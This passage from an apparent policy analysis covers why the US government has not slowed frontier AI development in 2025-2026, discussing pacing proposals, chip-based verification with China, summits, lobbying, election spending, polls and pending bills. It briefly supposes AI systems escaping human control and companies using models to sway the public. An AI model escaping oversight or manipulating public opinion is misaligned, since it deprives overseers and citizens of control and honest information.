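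3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies could automate their research only with models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work was, and the company would have to stay below a maximum.

They would start with the simplest measures and use either the second or the third, but not both. The second option is strict because it leaves only 5 percent of a company's computing power for everything else, including training better models. Auditors could check the shares fairly easily. But a company with so much capacity to sell might cut its prices, which would make distillation cheaper for Chinese developers.

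Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would work better than the other options if officials ran it well, because a company could still move fast when it had good evidence of safety. But it's also the easiest option to abuse or get wrong, since it depends on judgment. Their example limit is a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, or about 11 percent over a year, which most people would find alarmingly high.

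They also say the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. That may be true of the practical work, but no American law clearly gives the government power to license training. Even people who doubt that pacing is needed can support preparation, which would make pacing cheaper and more effective. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds some evidence that AI research is becoming fully automated but describes severe harm from this as less certain. It still recommends some preparation.

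### How each side could check the other

A joint slowdown would avoid giving up the lead, but each government would worry that the other was training models in secret. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights and training processes. The think tank also sees no incentive for the United States to bind itself by treaty when it could regulate its own companies, and expects those companies to resist inspection. It thinks a lasting agreement may come only after a crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a small crisis of this kind, but it has led only to calls for a slowdown, not to limits on development.

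Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by monitoring chips instead of models. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- A worldwide registry could record who owns each advanced chip, and inspectors could check where it was.
- Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities and keep records of large jobs for auditors.
- Chips could contain a limit on how much computing they do, or need a fresh license from time to time to keep working.
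- Hardware could restrict how many chips work together, which would make a large training run much harder.

Some of these methods reveal little about a model's design, which partly addresses Chatham House's objection about secrets. But Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some methods are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes. China might also distrust American chips with built-in controls, since it already had doubts about Nvidia's H20.

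A big training run would be hard to hide. With 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H200, a developer would need about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the site would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. With only 10,000 chips, the same run would take nearly ten months but draw a tenth of the power, so it would be easier to conceal. A complete registry of chips would be difficult because many smuggled chips are already in China.

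Inspectors also can't learn much about better algorithms by counting chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit on training runs as methods improved, but inspectors might not know about a secret improvement until much later.

Imperfect inspections could still be good enough. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed, one secretly goes back to full speed, and inspectors find out after six months. The cheater would have gained three months on its rival. If China cheated, an eight-month American lead would shrink to five months. The remaining lead would be much smaller if the United States is really only four months ahead, or if automated research made those six months unusually productive.

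### The talks of September and November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, but they are not known to have agreed to limit its development. After their first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold formal talks on AI governance. Bessent said in June that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead." According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

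The September summit in Washington produced a few written commitments. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

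The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on security risks and said AI should stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

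The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The written statements from the talks don't contain this promise, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise would go further than President Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But because it concerns how armies use AI, both countries could honor it while racing to build better models.

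These talks don't show that China would slow down. Xi's appeals for safety required no sacrifice from him, and he has not offered to limit Chinese developers. But the talks don't support Bessent's certainty either, because the United States is not known to have asked China whether it would slow down. At the Shenzhen meeting, it was Trump who rejected common rules. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration should at least raise pacing with China and find out what China would accept.

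### Who gains from talk of a race

Critics also suspect that companies like the idea of a race because it helps them. A company that presents itself as a national champion can ask for fewer rules at home, tighter restrictions on foreign rivals, or both. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American worries about the misuse of AI turned into a policy of promoting American companies and slowing China.

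Karpf prefers to describe the race as a fight among American companies for customers and investors. He points out that Anthropic, which warns about a Chinese lead, reportedly saw a potential market of $30 trillion. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that the company treats its beliefs about China as articles of faith and ignores evidence against them.

Nvidia appeals to the race with China to argue for selling chips there, while Anthropic appeals to it to argue for withholding them. Their commercial interests don't prove either of them wrong. Amodei has also used the American lead to argue for slowing down, not only for restricting China. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

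Officials who say that China is the only obstacle to slowing down could make this claim more credible by naming the terms on which they would accept a joint slowdown. None is known to have done so.

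## Economic stakes, lobbying, public opinion and legal doubt

Rivalry with China is only one possible reason the US government has not tried to slow AI development. A slowdown could hurt the economy, AI companies spend heavily on politics, President Trump doubts the danger, and the law is unclear. Each of these may make officials reluctant, but their beliefs about the danger best explain why policy changed when it did. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Members of Congress have responded with strict bills, but none has become law.

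### What a slowdown would cost

AI investment has become important to the whole American economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information processing equipment and software, which includes data center hardware, accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 percent of the economy.

Furman's figure overstates what a slowdown would cost. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to American output. For this reason, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, has argued that AI investment added very little to US growth in 2025. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices might also have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

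A rough calculation for 2026 gives a smaller number. If the International Energy Agency's forecast is right, five big technology companies will invest about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to about 1 percent of the American economy. Without it, the United States would directly lose at most about one percentage point of growth, and less after subtracting imports and foreign projects.

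The stock market may worry politicians more. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, partly because investors expected big profits from AI. If all seven stocks fell by 30 percent and the others didn't move, the index would fall by about 10 percent. Trump pays attention to markets. In April 2025 he paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, when stocks and government bonds had fallen sharply.

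A slowdown would also quickly affect construction workers. Thousands of people may help build a large data center, but often only one or two hundred work there once it opens, so construction jobs depend on companies continuing to build.

The cost of a slowdown depends on its form. If the government limited training but let companies keep selling their existing models, the companies would still earn money and need data centers. Investors who had paid for faster progress would lose money, but customers would keep the tools they already use. Economic stakes are therefore a good reason to avoid a long halt to data center construction, but a poor reason to refuse cheaper steps, such as letting companies coordinate a slowdown without fear of antitrust suits.

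### What AI companies spend in Washington

About a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, up from 11 percent a few years earlier, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. The group counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI at least once, so many may have worked mostly on other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' income from AI-related work that year at almost $130 million. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

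Spending on lobbying has kept growing in 2026. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. Issue One (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

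Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and some binding safety rules. Anthropic and its allies have spent heavily in support of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," but he is right that the industry has far more money than most of its critics.

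Companies got some of the decisions they lobbied for. Trump shortened the review period in his June 2026 executive order after companies objected to the draft, and he approved H200 sales to China after Nvidia lobbied for them. But the export order against Anthropic and the November rule on rented chips both hurt leading companies. Lobbying seems to have shaped details and won some exceptions, but it hasn't let the industry block every measure that hurts it.

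### The money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes their aims and largest donors. The fundraising totals come from the groups themselves, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026):

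| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Well-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Total raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |

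Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit associated with Public First and specified that the group could not spend it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Alex Bores's race for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who favored light regulation.

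Both networks still had high win rates, but a group can achieve that by funding candidates who were going to win anyway. When a news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu was published, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost. Public First's candidates had won ten of 11 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this pattern at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

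In the general election, AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races. The most they spent on one was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

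Fortune (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, after 35 elections. Still, money can influence politicians without changing who wins, because a member of Congress may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target. Fairshake's supporters point out that it spent about $200 million in 2024 and that Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law the next year. But few voters cared much about cryptocurrency, and many have strong opinions about AI, so accepting AI money is also a risk for a politician.

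### What officials believe about the danger

Vice President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit in February 2025, and Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026. These remarks are only moderately good evidence of what they think, because a politician who opposes regulation for other reasons has a motive to play down the risk.

Their administration has taken some risks seriously. Its July 2025 AI plan acknowledged that experts often can't explain why a model produces a particular answer, and proposed research on controlling AI systems. In 2026 officials acted quickly once Anthropic's Mythos models showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. But the June executive order defines the models it covers only by their hacking ability. Officials seem to find the misuse of AI by criminals and foreign spies more believable than AI escaping human control.

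People who work in national security are familiar with hacking and already have agencies that deal with it. Treasury officials can imagine what an attack on the banks would cost. The loss of control that worries Amodei has no close precedent, and even the break-in at Hugging Face could look to officials like an ordinary security failure.

The administration has also done little to look for a way out of the race with China, so fear of China is probably not the only thing keeping it from slowing AI development.

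There are signs of a small shift. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The September accord had set no date for this. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

### Why majorities haven't moved policy

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Half of the voters in another poll that month agreed (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll, asked people to choose between safety and innovation. In October, more than half of voters opposed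 companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

The two polls with the most detail available are these:

| | Associated Press and NORC | *Trump and AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,140 adults | 1,007 likely voters |
| Dates | September 24–28, 2026 | September 15–16, 2026 |
| Margin of error | 2.9 points | 4 points |
| Question | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" |
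| Answers | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Safety 76%, innovation 12%, not sure 11% |

Neither question is about a particular policy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want better schools or job protection rather than limits on training runs. The second question also makes safety sound as if it has no drawbacks, since it doesn't mention China, higher prices or lost jobs.

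In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten people said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Competition with China is therefore a much lower priority for the public than for Trump.

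This has done limited damage to his standing among his own supporters. In *Trump and AI*, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first, but only 18 percent disapproved of his AI policy, while 40 percent approved and the rest weren't sure. And 77 percent approved of him as president. Many Republicans seem to disagree with him on AI without holding it against him, or perhaps without knowing his position.

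Democrats have not gained much from the issue either. In the Associated Press poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent the Republican Party, and 39 percent neither. Parties respond faster when they expect an issue to win or lose them votes.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A frontier developer could lose billions of dollars because of one clause in a bill, so it hires lobbyists to read every draft. A worried voter has little reason to do the same. But people do organize against local data centers, which fits Olson's argument because those who live next to a site also have a lot at stake.

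Congress also moves slowly. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. A bipartisan group had just asked House leaders to act immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Speaker Mike Johnson feared that rushing into regulation would help China. The Congress elected in November doesn't meet until January 2027, so the election can't have changed this yet.

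### Do officials lack authority or will?

By December 2026, several members of Congress had proposed bills to give the government clear powers over frontier models. The bills indicate what these members think existing law lacks.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a fairly mild bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would also let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill, has not formally joined the revised version.

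Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, who had published its outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

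| Bill | Main new power | Development or release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models after independent evaluations | Mostly release |
| MONITOR Act | License advanced models before release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Place government evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Both |
| Superintelligence ban | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development | Both |

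The MONITOR Act would write into law much of what the administration already does informally. The SAFE AI Act would go further. It would let officials test a model before its developer used it in-house, which would close a large gap in the current review. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and obey limits on capability growth or on inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with pacing, and say it would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

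Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within a year, most of the law would come too late, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt AI development or use. Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, and so far the bill has one Republican sponsor.

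These proposals support the view that officials lack clear authority to limit training. But Congress also writes laws to make an unwilling president act, so a new bill doesn't prove that existing powers are useless. The administration's record suggests that political will matters more than legal authority. Its export order against Anthropic rested on doubtful law, and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company had no legal basis. Since the administration was willing to take those legal risks, legal doubt alone doesn't explain why it hasn't slowed AI.

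The federal government has also not used the legally safer options to slow AI development. Officials are not known to have started the process for an antitrust waiver, and they have used the terms of federal contracts mainly to make suppliers accept more military uses. Legal doubt would matter much more to a government that had decided to slow development. A company ordered to stop a training run could challenge the order in court, and months of uncertainty would make any limit hard to enforce.

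### Why policy changed in 2025 and 2026

US policy loosened in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and tightened in June 2026, when his administration restricted access to three models. The United States was competing with China throughout, so rivalry alone can't explain either change.

| Explanation | January 2025: looser policy | June 2026: stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Already strong under Biden | Still strong |
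| Economic stakes | Large | Larger, which should have favored looser policy |
| Political money | Some leading AI investors had supported Trump | Opponents of strict rules had raised far more |
| Officials' beliefs | A president who doubted AI's dangers replaced one who had ordered safety reporting | Mythos convinced officials that AI hacking was a serious danger |
| Existing legal powers | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |

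Rivalry with China intensified in some ways. DeepSeek's R1 model made the American lead look smaller, but it came out on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so it can't have caused the decision. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. The policy changed in January 2025 because the election brought in a president with different advisers, donors and views about risk.

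Donors may have influenced those views. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump in the same month as the platform. But Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, and policy became stricter in June 2026, after the group had raised over $140 million. This suggests that donations didn't control policy.

The best explanation for the second change is that a specific danger became hard to deny. The National Security Agency was reportedly worried even before Amazon's warning, so the explanation doesn't rely only on inferring officials' beliefs from their later actions.

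Rivalry, economic stakes and legal doubt can still help explain why neither Biden nor Trump limited the size of training runs or the rate at which models could improve. For that to change, officials would probably have to become as worried about AI development as they were about hacking in June 2026.

### Have states held back before?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected historical cases that suggest governments will sometimes give up a technology that promises them a large advantage. For example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust to make an area uninhabitable. All three abandoned them, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

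How far this applies to AI is unclear. The three countries had nuclear weapons, which were more useful to them, so they may have given up very little. Maas admits that governments' motives are often hard to untangle. But weapons that nobody built leave few traces, so historians may be missing other cases of restraint.

Maas also thinks restraint will be harder for AI. Past projects were easier to stop when they took many years, earned nothing along the way and depended on a single institution. AI developers sell each new model, and several companies are competing to build the next. Public dislike has also helped stop technologies. In 2022, Maas thought AI faced less of it, but the 2026 polls and votes against data centers suggest this has changed.

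### Could the option disappear?

Barnett warns that a government that waits may later find it politically impossible to restrain AI. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, they will notice what they would lose by limiting it more than the risks of continuing. Companies will have invested on the assumption that models keep improving. Many people may also become attached to AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs. Barnett thinks this dependence would be hard to reverse.

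Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political and economic power. Their leaders tend to believe in building advanced AI and to expect to benefit from it, and they could use their models to persuade the public. He mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He thinks company influence is reversible, but that it could deepen society's dependence and make governments less willing to accept international inspections.

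So far the evidence for this is mixed. Investment has grown, as Barnett would expect, and so has lobbying. But wider use of AI has not made most Americans want faster progress, and the super PACs' money had little effect on competitive elections. Barnett himself says that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI. He also suggests letting people keep using existing models, which would make restraint less disruptive because people who depend on today's AI may not need more capable AI.

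In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually because organizations take years to adopt new tools, which will give governments time to respond as problems appear. They think restricting who can build AI would concentrate power in a few companies or governments and leave everyone else less able to cope with an attack or accident. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security.

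This argument is strongest for harms that depend on many people using AI. It is weaker if a single developer's internal system could cause a catastrophe, or if AI research speeds up so much that society has no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote their essay before the acceleration that worries Amodei.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach different conclusions from Barnett, but both sides want governments to gather better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor include reports of incidents in this, and Barnett wants governments to collect similar information before deciding whether to stop anything. They disagree more about his other preparations, such as tracking chips and limiting chip production to a few producers. Barnett sees these as precautions with little downside, while someone who expects AI to change society gradually may see a system of control that governments would be tempted to use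 too early.
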